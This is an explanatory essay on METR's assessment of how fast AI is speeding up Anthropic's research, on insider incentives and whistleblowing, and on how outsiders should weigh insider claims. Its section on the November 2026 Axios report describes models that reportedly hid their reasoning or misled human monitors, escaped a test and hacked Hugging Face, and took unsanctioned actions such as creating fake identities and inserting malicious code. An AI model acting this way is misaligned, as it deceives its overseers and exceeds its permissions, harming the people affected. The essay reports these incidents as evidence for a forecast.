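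METR therefore considered four shortages that might stop the pace from rising: new algorithmic ideas, computing power for training, computing power for experiments, and data. It found no evidence that any of them would seriously hold back progress in the next 12 months. According to Rodriguez, METR also could not rule out a much faster pace within six months.

METR was not confident in this part of its assessment. Its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the 11 weeks as it received more detailed information, and further details might have changed it again. Anthropic redacted the analysis, so this is the hardest part of the report for an outsider to use. However, forecasts depend on it more than on the difference between 1.4 and 1.9.

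### "Less than a factor of 2"

Whether the figure is above or below two matters especially to Anthropic, because its safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, the company plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development.

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had not reached the threshold. It said progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2", which Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) summarized as AI making research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

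METR calculated the figure from Anthropic's private numbers and got 1.97. Anthropic's statement that it was below two was therefore accurate but gave readers a poor idea of the truth. They might have guessed 1.3 or 1.5, and would not have known that the company was within 2% of its own threshold. The uncertainty was so large that the true pace could easily have been past it. METR published a separate review of this part of the risk report on the same day as its assessment. KSL reported that METR, which had also seen a private version of the risk report, thought the public one understated the acceleration.

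METR (2026) had raised a related problem earlier, in its review of Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace a researcher. METR objected that the company's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it. A model that can't replace a researcher might still help each one get much more done, and the company's overall pace could double long before anyone became replaceable.

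Ajeya Cotra, a member of technical staff at METR, read the assessment as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Anthropic later wrote in a filing for its stock market listing that it had crossed the threshold, judging by its current pace and what it expected from its next models.

### The redactions and McCandlish's defense

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic said it made redactions to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR published a table showing which evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had told METR to remove.

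Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the decision in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the details of what was driving the acceleration were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them would show other companies how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He called this a tradeoff, thought Anthropic had made the right choice, and promised that the company would publish its own analysis.

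His argument is strong for training methods and the details of particular experiments. It is weaker for plain numbers, such as how much faster one stage of training had become, because a rival can't copy a technique from its result. But a result can still help a rival decide what to work on, as when OpenAI's o1 showed other companies that reinforcement learning on written reasoning was worth the money. An outsider can't tell how many of Anthropic's redactions were plain numbers and how many were methods or experimental details.

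METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgment far more than is ideal. There are some reasons to trust that judgment. METR began with the opposite expectation, and it reached a conclusion that Anthropic had understated in public. McCandlish, who could see all the evidence, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. But some of the METR researchers who worked on the project did not come to believe in a doubling, though most did.

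In October, Anthropic took in six METR staff as embedded evaluators on looser terms than before. They can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions (CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*).

### Checkable tasks, a slow baseline and a single company

The index covers "well-specified" tasks, which *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* (Chan and Huamani) describes as tasks that software or a language model can grade, unlike messy ones that are harder to define. Reinforcement learning works best on these tasks, so scores could rise twice as fast while a model's judgment or its grasp of an unfamiliar business improves at the old rate.

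The index can also miss real gains. METR pointed out that improvement in AI's scores on mathematics benchmarks had not sped up much, even as AI was helping to solve problems that had gone unsolved for decades. METR therefore listed the index as a reason it might be underestimating the acceleration, as well as a reason it might be overestimating it.

Another weakness is that METR compared the past year with Anthropic's own earlier pace, which it thought might have been unusually low. Anthropic's acceleration looks smaller when measured against other companies' models. The company may have spent the past year catching up, or its earlier models may have been less closely tuned to the tests than its rivals' were. If Anthropic's normal pace before October 2025 should have been 16 points a year instead of about 13.6, its recent 26 points a year would be 1.6 times that pace instead of 1.9.

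This weakness also limits what the result shows about the industry. METR studied only one company, and a company that catches up with its rivals accelerates by its own standards without moving the frontier any faster. In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its progress.

### What the public data showed

Outsiders had been looking for an acceleration for months and had found an earlier one, in 2024. Epoch AI saw it in three of its four measures and attributed it to models trained to reason. That acceleration began around the start of METR's baseline, so METR's doubling would be a second one, unless Anthropic had been late to benefit from reasoning.

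The public index showed little sign of a second acceleration until very recently. The best score in Epoch AI's data was about 133 in September 2024, and two years later Epoch AI put the growth since then at about 14 points a year. At that rate, the best score would have reached only about 163 by November 2026. On November 9, four days after METR's report, Anthropic publicly released Fable 5.2, which Epoch AI scored at 174 in "The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026". One record can't establish a trend, but METR's finding would lead people to expect a score like this.

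Other outsiders looked at revenue. Todd found that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Todd also noticed that OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. Total growth can therefore accelerate even if neither company's growth does, because Anthropic becomes a larger part of the total.

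| Year | Company growing 3.5-fold | Company growing tenfold | Growth of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90 | 10 | |
| 1 | 315 | 100 | 4.2-fold |
| 2 | 1,103 | 1,000 | 5.1-fold |
| 3 | 3,859 | 10,000 | 6.6-fold |

In this invented example, neither company's growth rate ever rises, so Todd could not tell from revenue whether the technology itself was improving faster. Anthropic's revenue would be better evidence if it kept growing tenfold a year once the company made up most of the total.

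After METR's report, the economist Karthik Tadepalli used public data to check whether the result came from Anthropic catching up or from differences in how companies tuned their models to tests. He expected to cast doubt on the result but ended up convinced by it. His check is useful because it doesn't depend on trusting METR. It also suggests that people could have learned more from the public data than most had noticed, although Tadepalli already knew what to look for.

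### How forecasters responded

On November 10, the AI Futures Project sharply shortened its AI timelines and named METR's report as the biggest reason. thezvi summarizes the main changes. Eli Lifland moved his median forecast for a "superhuman AI researcher", which can take over AI research, from about 2030 to 2027. The forecasters who wrote the update all now think such a system will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

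Lifland's median moved by about three years, roughly 14 times the 2.5 months of foresight that Buck Shlegeris expected from a job at a frontier company. Lifland learned from the report that AI might already be speeding up AI research substantially, rather than anything about a particular model's release, and in his forecasting model that effect compounds. The group calculated that, if METR is right, AI's contribution to progress is five months ahead of the schedule in its AI 2027 scenario. Daniel Kokotajlo had given only about a 4% chance to an acceleration in the benchmark trends like the one that occurred.

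That makes the new forecasts sensitive to the least certain parts of METR's assessment. If the true pace is 1.4 times the old one, or if AI accounts for much less than 80% of the increase, much of the case for 2027 disappears.

Several other well-informed outsiders moved in the same direction. Ryan Greenblatt wrote that he had been seriously wrong and that the report made superintelligence within one to two years seem much more likely. Shlegeris now gives about a one-in-three chance that a company will build superintelligence within the next year. Cotra wrote that some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, but also called for much more and much better concrete evidence.

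Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who sits on OpenAI's board, gave the most alarming forecast. In three days of talks in November and an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he predicted very rapid progress and said that AI systems might take control within 6 to 12 months. He urged companies to pause until alignment and security were in much better shape. Mother Jones quoted him as seeing "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people, or of the government's overthrow. He gave no probability, so the forecast will be hard to score. He was speaking for himself, but as a board member he may know things about OpenAI that the public doesn't, so his forecast may not be purely a reaction to METR's report.

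Nearly all of these responses rely on the same assessment, and the people involved know one another well, so the responses are not independent confirmations. Mother Jones notes that Cotra and Christiano are married. It also considers the idea of an overthrow of the government by May an outlier, even among people worried about AI. One skeptic of rapid self-improvement thought the report was "missing too much" to be convincing. Ramez Naam's case against the benchmarks used little data from Anthropic, so it can't test METR's result.

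### Had Anthropic already said so?

thezvi, whose real name is Zvi Mowshowitz, thought that the companies' own statements had already conveyed the news. "You should have made a lot of these updates months ago," he wrote. He also worried that some forecasters were now overreacting and treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome.

Readers can check his argument against Anthropic's public statements during 2026. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* covers Anthropic's warning in June.

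| When | What Anthropic told the public |
|---|---|
| April | Doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain its staff were reporting |
| June | Recursive self-improvement might be closer than many believe, and the world should have the option to slow down or pause |
| August | AI had made research significantly faster, but by less than a factor of 2 |
| September | Claude led 26% of measured AI research and development, compared with under 1% in February |
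| September | The speed-up was at least 1.5 times |
| By early November | The speed-up was about 1.7 times |

Thezvi is right about the direction of change. From June onward, anyone who believed what Anthropic said should have expected AI to be speeding up the company's research. In September, Dario Amodei also called on companies to improve their models more slowly, which he would have had less reason to do if progress had been steady.

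He is also largely right about the size. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of at most 1.3 this year. When METR published its estimate of 1.9, Anthropic had already given a figure of 1.7, two-thirds of the way from 1.3 to 1.9. But the first number that clearly contradicted Greenblatt appeared only six weeks before the report. Anthropic's published reasoning in April had supported his expectation, and its August wording was consistent with almost any speed-up below two. To update "months ago", an outsider would have had to believe the company's warnings and disregard some of its numbers.

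Public statements contained much less about why the pace had changed and whether it would keep rising. METR's evaluators, who didn't work for Anthropic, estimated AI's share and searched for bottlenecks. These findings move a forecast by years, but they are mostly redacted, so the forecasters who adopted them were trusting METR much as thezvi thinks they should have trusted Anthropic.

METR's researchers didn't expect a substantial acceleration until they saw the internal data, even though they had reviewed Anthropic's earlier risk reports, tested its models and spoken to its staff for years. They had seen more of the company than almost any other outsider, so their surprise is the best evidence against the claim that the news was already public.

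## Why might insiders overstate, understate or withhold what they know?

AI companies gain most by exaggerating what their models will eventually do and saying little about what the models can do now. A bold timeline attracts investors and recruits, and nobody can disprove it for years. A precise account of a current model can help rivals, alarm customers or bring in regulators. Employees who contradict the company may lose their jobs or valuable shares. These motives don't prove that anyone has misled the public, and much of the distortion probably comes from people who believe what they say.

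### Money, recruits, attention and regulation

Scientists were promising funders ambitious dates long before today's AI companies existed. In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram predicted that researchers could simulate a human brain within ten years. The European Union later backed his Human Brain Project, a program worth about €1 billion, but by 2019 no one had simulated a human brain.

Fear of a rival can also raise money. In 1982 Japan began its Fifth Generation project to build machines that could reason. American companies set up a joint research consortium in response, and the US Defense Department began its own large program. The Japanese project missed most of its goals. In 1992 The New York Times reported that some American computer scientists privately admitted that colleagues had perhaps exaggerated the threat to win government support.

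Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described how OpenAI and Anthropic, before selling shares to the public, had to persuade Wall Street that they were growing fast and governments that their models were safe enough. A warning that a model is dangerously good at hacking can serve both purposes, since it also implies that the product is impressive.

Anthropic's launch of Mythos Preview shows how restricting a model can attract attention. According to *Release tension* (2026), JPMorgan Chase was the only bank on the first list of companies with access. Within days, the board of an Asian lender had called in its chief executive to explain how the lender could get access. The publicity doesn't mean Anthropic exaggerated. A month later, the model roughly doubled the record for the 80% time horizon in METR's tests.

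Recruiting influenced how much OpenAI planned to reveal about its research. In a 2016 email that the company later published, its co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote that sharing all its research was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes", though OpenAI could become less open as it got closer to building AI. Nobody seems to have published similar evidence that a company gave a shorter timeline for AGI to attract staff, although the motive is obvious, because engineers take part of their pay in shares, which are worth more if AGI is close.

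Companies also want to influence the laws that will govern them. In June 2026 Dario Amodei called for binding regulation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models*. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, the podcaster Rob Wiblin criticized a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately. By his account, the government could halt a training run only if the Commerce Secretary persuaded a court that the risk was imminent and that no milder measure would work. A court order to halt training would expire after 45 days, and the bill would stop states from requiring companies to publish safety plans or report incidents.

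Wiblin is a critic describing a leaked draft, and Anthropic may have thought a narrow power was the most that Congress would pass. But the draft shows how the incentive to exaggerate can reverse. A company benefits from describing AI as dangerous while it wants Congress to act. Once a law like this one passed, the company would benefit from playing down any immediate danger, and it would hold most of the evidence.

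### Reasons to say less

Companies in any industry protect trade secrets, as OpenAI did with its reasoning method before o1. AI companies also keep secrets because they fear a faster and more dangerous race, a reason Anthropic cited when it redacted METR's report.

The clearest documented understatement is Anthropic's "less than a factor of 2" in August, when its private figures implied 1.97. Nobody outside the company knows why it chose that wording. It may have been cautious about an uncertain number, or it may have wanted to avoid saying how close it was to its own safety threshold.

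Commercial deadlines can also make a company less candid about its testing. US Senator Grassley (2024) wrote to OpenAI about a Washington Post report that the company had rushed its safety tests of GPT-4o to meet its own May launch date. The Post's account came from employees, two months after the launch.

Companies sometimes disclose facts that could hurt their business. In September 2026, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would at first get access to its strongest cybersecurity abilities. This admission probably reduced OpenAI's sales, so it is more believable than a boast would have been.

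### "The AI Timelines Scam"

Jessica Taylor, who had worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, made the best-known case against trusting insiders in her 2019 essay "The AI Timelines Scam". She described an organization that expected AGI within about 20 years but kept many of its reasons secret, because revealing them might help someone build AGI sooner. A colleague of hers admired this as a lie nobody could disprove.

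Taylor argued that short timelines spread because they bring in money, and because fear of a rival justifies both secrecy and a bigger budget. She also thought the field punished its critics. After the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in 1965 that existing methods could not produce general intelligence, AI researchers at MIT avoided being seen at lunch with him. When Gary Marcus criticized deep learning half a century later, researchers told him to publish at scientific conferences instead of in magazines, or to propose something better. Taylor thought most proponents of short timelines were deceiving themselves rather than consciously lying, and she considered it possible but unlikely that some had private evidence.

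Readers reasonably objected that the word "scam" blurs the difference between fraud and honest bias, and that an executive's motive to exaggerate is not evidence that AGI is far away. One reader noted that most of the people he knew with short timelines worked at nonprofits. Another pointed out that nonprofits have their own reasons to call a technology dangerous, since people then seek their advice.

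Others replied that AI researchers faced at least as much pressure to give long timelines. In 2019 the respectable view in the field was that AGI was a long way off. Some researchers had lived through earlier funding collapses and feared another if the field promised too much.

Insiders can also have sincere reasons for secrecy. Someone who believes that two known techniques would combine into a far more powerful system can't explain that belief without giving away the idea. One reader suggested a compromise: forecasters could publish their probabilities and say how much of their reasoning they are holding back. For example, a forecaster might give AGI a 40% chance by 2035 and add that the figure would be 30% on public evidence alone. Readers would then know that ten points of the forecast rested on reasoning they couldn't check.

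Another reply, common in more recent debates, is that companies and their investors bet heavily on their own forecasts by buying chips and data centers that would be a terrible investment if AI stopped improving. That is better evidence than an interview, but much of the money belongs to outside investors, who have misjudged new technologies before, and founders can get rich even if their company never builds AGI. Ordinary demand for coding agents might also repay the cost of a data center. The spending suggests that companies expect AI to become much more useful, but it doesn't show whether they expect AGI by 2028 or by 2040. It also gives them a reason to hide later doubts, because a company that has borrowed and built on the assumption of rapid progress could ruin itself by announcing a delay.

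Six years after Taylor's essay, one commenter wrote of having been far too pessimistic about AI's practical effects. Whatever their motives, AI's boosters were right in 2019 that most people underrated it. The essay's account of the incentives still holds up, but readers who took it as a reason to expect little progress from AI would have been badly wrong.

### Honest mistakes

Besides attracting people who already expect AGI soon, a frontier company shows them the same internal results and surrounds them with the same colleagues, so they tend to make the same mistakes. This makes their agreement less informative than it looks. If the errors of any two employees have a correlation of ρ, the average of n employees' forecasts is only as reliable as the average of this many independent ones:

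n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Anthropic's survey in August covered 1,334 staff. If their errors have a correlation of just 0.1, their average is about as informative as 10 independent opinions, and at 0.5 it is about as informative as two. Nobody has measured the actual correlation, and the same problem affects outsiders who read one another's forecasts.

People who work with a new model every day can overestimate or underestimate it. Employees share its best results, and a programmer may remember the afternoon when it did a week's work but forget the hours spent correcting it. In METR's 2025 experiment, programmers thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. But someone who spends all day fixing a model's errors can also fail to notice how quickly it is improving. Mira Murati was OpenAI's chief technology officer when she said in 2024 that its internal models were "not that far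 ahead" of what the public could use, a few months before o1 was released.

Knowledge can be hard to separate from company culture. In September 2026, a researcher resigning from Anthropic said that more senior employees were more concerned about the risks (Fortune, 2026). Senior staff may worry more because they see more of the evidence. But they have also had longer to absorb their colleagues' views, and doubters may have left before becoming senior.

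A sudden change of mind among insiders is more informative, because hiring and culture usually change too slowly to explain it. The AI commentator Andrew Curran wrote that attitudes among people he knew at the labs began to shift in June, which he attributed to what they were seeing in internal tests. Such a shift would suggest new evidence, but this is one person's impression, and alarm can also spread quickly among colleagues.

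### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn" letter

For years, outsiders could learn little from the silence of former OpenAI employees. The company's exit agreement barred them from ever criticizing it, and even from acknowledging that the agreement existed, according to Kelsey Piper's reporting for Vox, quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. In a letter to OpenAI, members of Congress Warren and Trahan (2024) wrote that those who broke the terms could lose all the equity they had already earned. For some, this equity was potentially worth millions of dollars, according to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*.

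In May 2024 Sam Altman apologized for a provision that let OpenAI take back vested equity. He said that the company had never taken back anyone's and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then published leaked documents containing it, signed by Altman and other executives, though his signature doesn't prove that he had read the provision. Fortune (2025) reported that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to its competitor Anthropic, later accused Altman in a court filing of lying to staff about how much he knew.

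The threat could work even if OpenAI never carried it out. Outsiders could not tell whether a former employee kept quiet because they had no complaints or because they had serious ones and a large shareholding to lose.

On June 4, 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" (Whistleblower Network News, *Open Letter from OpenAI Employees Highlights Concerns Around Oversight and Whistleblower Protections*, 2024). According to Crowley's *Internal politics* (2024), they wrote that AI companies had "substantial non-public information" about what their systems could do and how risky they were. TechRepublic lists four demands: that companies stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism, set up an anonymous way to report risks, support open criticism and not retaliate against whistleblowers.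 They accepted that companies could still protect trade secrets, so they were asking for the freedom to describe dangers, not to publish training methods.

In the summer of 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's confidentiality agreements were illegally restrictive. Senator Chuck Grassley asked OpenAI how many employees had sought permission since 2023 to give information to federal authorities. OpenAI said it had never tried to stop staff from talking to regulators.

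### What has changed since 2024

OpenAI removed the clause from its standard exit papers and told former staff that it would not enforce it. In October 2024 it published its whistleblowing policy. Nine months later it was still the only company assessed in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* to have published its policy in full. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reported in December 2025 that Anthropic was about to publish one too. The article criticized OpenAI's policy for sending complaints through the company's legal team, which would also have to defend the company against them.

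Similar terms survived at Google DeepMind. In October 2026 two researchers who had resigned from the company in Britain over Google's military work revealed that their contracts banned criticism for life (IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*). Google dropped the lifetime restriction for new employees and told staff it would not enforce the ban against people who left, but it did not change existing contracts. British law already voids such a term where it would block a legally protected disclosure, but one employee feared the term would still intimidate people.

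It has become much easier for staff to express a general opinion. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that becomes necessary (Fortune (2026)). Only 13 people had signed the 2024 letter. But the new signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, so many employees were agreeing with their bosses. Even so, 267 of the 1,134 signatories on an early copy of the list withheld their names (akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier*).

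Sharing internal information remains far riskier. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. The Wall Street Journal reported that the company accused them of giving it to an outside AI safety organization, according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. Representative Greg Casar said it looked as though OpenAI was firing whistleblowers. OpenAI has not said what the information was, so outsiders can't tell whether the researchers were warning about a danger, leaking a trade secret or doing both. Whatever the researchers revealed, other employees learned that they might lose their jobs for sharing information.

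### The Axios report of November 2026

The most dramatic recent claims from inside the companies are anonymous. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on November 24, cited more than two dozen sources who said that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. In some tests the models had reportedly been difficult or impossible to control, and some had hidden their reasoning or given misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors (IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*).

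Some of the sources thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. The headline on the Axios page, which described models "too powerful to ever release", was therefore stronger than what some of the sources believed.

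In the replies that news outlets quoted, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic disputed the main claim. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. These answers are compatible with serious alarm inside the companies, but also with the milder worries that any safety team would have.

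Outsiders can check parts of the report:

| Claim | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|
| Internal models are stronger than public ones | Anthropic has published scores for unreleased models, and an unreleased Claude model produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis |
| Models sometimes escape human control | OpenAI disclosed that its models broke out of a test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and Britain's AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions |
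| The newest models hide their reasoning | No test records from these models are public |
| Many employees think the models can't be safely released | No survey has asked them |

*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) describes the institute's findings, which include attempts to create fake online identities and to slip malicious code into an open-source project. Most of the 19 actions came from Mythos 5, a model that approved customers could already use. The findings make the newer claims more plausible, but they can't show how the unreleased models behave.

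The number of employees who share these fears is also uncertain. Axios's opening lines, reproduced in Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Employees Fear Models Are Too Unsafe to Ever Release* (2026), describe the sources as "familiar with the internal debates", so some may not work at either company. Even if two dozen of the sources were Anthropic staff, they would equal less than 2% of the number who answered its August survey. The claim that "many" employees have these fears therefore relies on the sources' impressions of their colleagues.

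Anonymity protects sources from being fired, being sued or losing their shares, and after OpenAI's dismissals in October few employees would have spoken without it. But readers can't tell whether an anonymous source has tested the models or only heard about them from colleagues. With two dozen sources, it is unlikely that one person invented the story, but several may have been repeating the same colleague's account. Readers also can't check whether a source's earlier warnings came true.

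The sources' financial interests are a modest reason to believe them, because employees with shares would usually lose money if the public decided that their company's best models were unsafe to sell. Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price for the first time on the morning Axios published its report, though nobody has shown that the report caused the fall. Some sources may have had other motives, such as winning an internal argument over whether to pause training.

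### Q* and the Mythos leak

The Q* rumors show that an anonymous report can be right about the technology and still mislead. In November 2023, just after OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated Altman, Reuters reported that researchers had sent the board a letter warning of a discovery they thought could threaten humanity. Its unnamed sources mentioned a project called Q*, which could solve school-level math problems. Reuters had not seen the letter. The Verge then quoted another anonymous source, who said that the board never received it and that research progress played no part in the dismissal.

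Much of the speculation went far beyond these reports. People tried to work out the method from the name Q*, and some decided that OpenAI had secretly built AGI. The project was real, and it led to o1. Anyone who took the rumor as a reason to expect faster progress in mathematics would have been right. There is still no public evidence that Q* was a threat to humanity or the reason for Altman's dismissal.

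The leak about Mythos in March 2026 was much easier to check because it consisted of documents. Anthropic had left draft blog posts in a data store that anyone could search. Fortune read them and asked the company about them, and it confirmed that they were genuine and blamed "human error" (Fortune (2026)). Twelve days later Anthropic announced the model. Still, the leak showed only what Anthropic planned to say. The drafts were publicity material, so their description of the model was shaped by the same incentives as any other announcement.

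The Axios report is closer to the reporting on Q* than to the Mythos leak. Outsiders can test its claims about the models' abilities if the companies release the models or publish more of their results, but they could test its claims about control only if they saw the records of the tests that went wrong.

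## How much should an insider's claim change an outsider's forecast?

An insider's claim should change an outsider's forecast only to the extent that insiders would be less likely to make it if it were false. By that standard, most statements from AI companies justify a small change, while an act that hurts the company can justify a large one. Anthropic's delay in training its next model is somewhere in between, because it hurt the company in some ways and helped it in others.

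### Prior odds and the likelihood ratio

The rule for updating a forecast comes from probability theory:

new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a 20% chance means odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

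Suppose an outsider gives a 20% chance that AI will take over a company's research by the end of 2027, and the company's staff then announce that this is on the way. Assume they would do so with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.6 if it were false:

- likelihood ratio = 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5
- new odds = 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375
- new probability = 0.375 / 1.375 ≈ 27%

Now suppose the company does something expensive that it would do with probability 0.3 if the claim were true and 0.05 if it were false. The act is six times as likely if the claim is true, so the likelihood ratio is 6, the new odds are 1.5 and the new probability is 60%.

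All these inputs are illustrative. Nobody has measured how often insiders make such claims when the claims are false, and reasonable people could choose quite different numbers.

| Starting probability | After the statement (ratio 1.5) | After the costly act (ratio 6) | If staff don't make the statement (ratio 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7% | 24% | 1% |
| 20% | 27% | 60% | 6% |
| 50% | 60% | 86% | 20% |

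The last column follows from the same assumptions. Staff would keep quiet with probability 0.1 if the claim were true and 0.4 if it were false, so their silence would lower the forecast much more than their statement raises it. The AI Futures Project uses this argument to explain why it gives insiders' claims some weight. If nobody at the AI companies expected to automate coding by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt that it will happen, so some researchers' expectation that it will must be some evidence for it.

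An insider's repeated claim should change an outsider's forecast much less than a new and more specific one. Most outsiders already know that Dario Amodei expects very powerful AI soon, so their forecasts include his opinion. But they would have reason to adjust again when, for example, Amodei (2026) wrote in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer.

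### Why two dozen sources may count as one

If 24 people independently make a statement with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the ratios multiply to 1.5²⁴, or about 17,000, which would raise a 20% forecast to 99.98%. If the 24 are colleagues repeating one person's impression, the other 23 add almost nothing and the forecast rises only to about 27%. If they are relaying three separate observations, the combined ratio is about 3.4 and the forecast rises to 46%.

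The anonymous Axios report in November relied on more than two dozen sources. Readers can't tell which of these cases applies or how many people the reporter approached. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. If 5% of them were alarmed, that would be about 265 people, so a good reporter could find two dozen whether alarm was common or rare.

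Signatures have a similar weakness. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by thezvi, takes July's "Pacing the Frontier" letter as proof that many AI company employees expect automated research to speed up soon. But it also admires how easy the drafters made the letter to sign. They asked for preparations, not an immediate slowdown, and wrote only of "a real risk" of rapid acceleration, so someone who thought the chance was 10% could sign in good conscience.

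Agreement between people at rival companies, who work with different internal models, is stronger evidence than agreement among colleagues. But their views still aren't fully independent, because they read the same papers and socialize with each other.

### Cheap talk

Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send and nobody can check it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel found in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that how much such a message can convey depends on how far the speaker's interests differ from the listener's.

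To apply their model to an AI company, suppose the company knows how fast its research is going on a scale from 0 to 100, where every value is equally likely, and always wants outsiders to believe a figure 10 points above the truth. If outsiders took its figures at face value, it would add 10 points. If they subtracted 10 to correct for this, it would add 20, so they can't believe any exact figure it gives.

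A vague message can still inform outsiders. The company can credibly tell them whether its pace is below or above 30. Outsiders will guess 15 if told it is below and 65 if told it is above, the midpoints of the two ranges. A company at exactly 30 would like them to guess 40, which is equally far from both. Companies below 30 prefer the lower guess and companies above 30 prefer the higher one, so none gains by lying. If the company wanted to exaggerate by 25 points or more, no message would convey anything.

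The flattering message spans 70 points of the scale and the modest one only 30, so an admission of slow progress is more informative than a boast. Google DeepMind's statement in October that it had seen no significant speed-up therefore deserves more weight than an equally vague claim of rapid progress. This no longer holds if the statement was mainly meant for regulators, whom a company may want to reassure.

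### Costly signals

Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explains how an act can be more convincing than words. In his example, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2, but employers can't tell them apart. Each unit of schooling costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive ones 0.5, perhaps because they find studying easier. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of schooling and 1 to everyone else. With schooling, a less productive worker would net 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, and a more productive one would net 2 − 0.75 = 1.25. Without it, either would get 1, so only the more productive workers choose schooling. Employers can then use schooling to identify them, even if it teaches them nothing.

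To be credible, a signal has to be harder to send for people who are bluffing than for people whose claim is true. Difficulty alone isn't enough, because if more and less able workers found schooling equally hard, either both would study or neither would, and employers would learn nothing about ability from it.

A company that invites in outside evaluators gives up staff time and some secrecy, and if it has exaggerated, it also risks exposure. Anthropic's decision to let METR examine its records was therefore evidence that it was not exaggerating, even before METR reported anything. Such an invitation is weaker evidence when evaluators can see or publish less, because exaggeration is then less likely to be exposed. thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have not delivered the full employee-like access they promised, partly because they want to protect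 their intellectual property.

### When silence is bad news

Two 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, study sellers who can prove how good their products are. The sellers can't lie, but they can withhold information. Both papers conclude that buyers should assume the worst about anything a seller withholds, and that sellers will therefore reveal everything.

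Suppose five companies could prove safety scores of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. If all of them stay silent, outsiders assume each has the average score, 30. The companies with 40 and 50 therefore publish their scores. The average among the silent companies is now 20, so the one with 30 publishes too. That lowers the average to 15, so the company with 20 publishes. The company with 10 has nothing to gain by publishing, but outsiders can work out its score from its silence.

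This reasoning fails when publishing helps rivals. Suppose the harm to each company from publishing is equivalent to losing 12 points. The company with 50 still publishes, because 38 is better than the assumed 30. The average among the silent companies falls to 25, so the company with 40 also publishes, because 28 is better than 25. The silent average is then 20, but the company with 30 would keep only 18 by publishing, so it stays silent. Outsiders can no longer distinguish it from the companies with 10 and 20. Robert Verrecchia analyzed this kind of harm in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983).

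Disclosure often has drawbacks for AI companies, so Anthropic's redactions in METR's report are weak evidence that it was hiding something embarrassing. It is also unclear what assuming the worst about an unpublished score would mean, since investors might fear a low score and regulators a high one.

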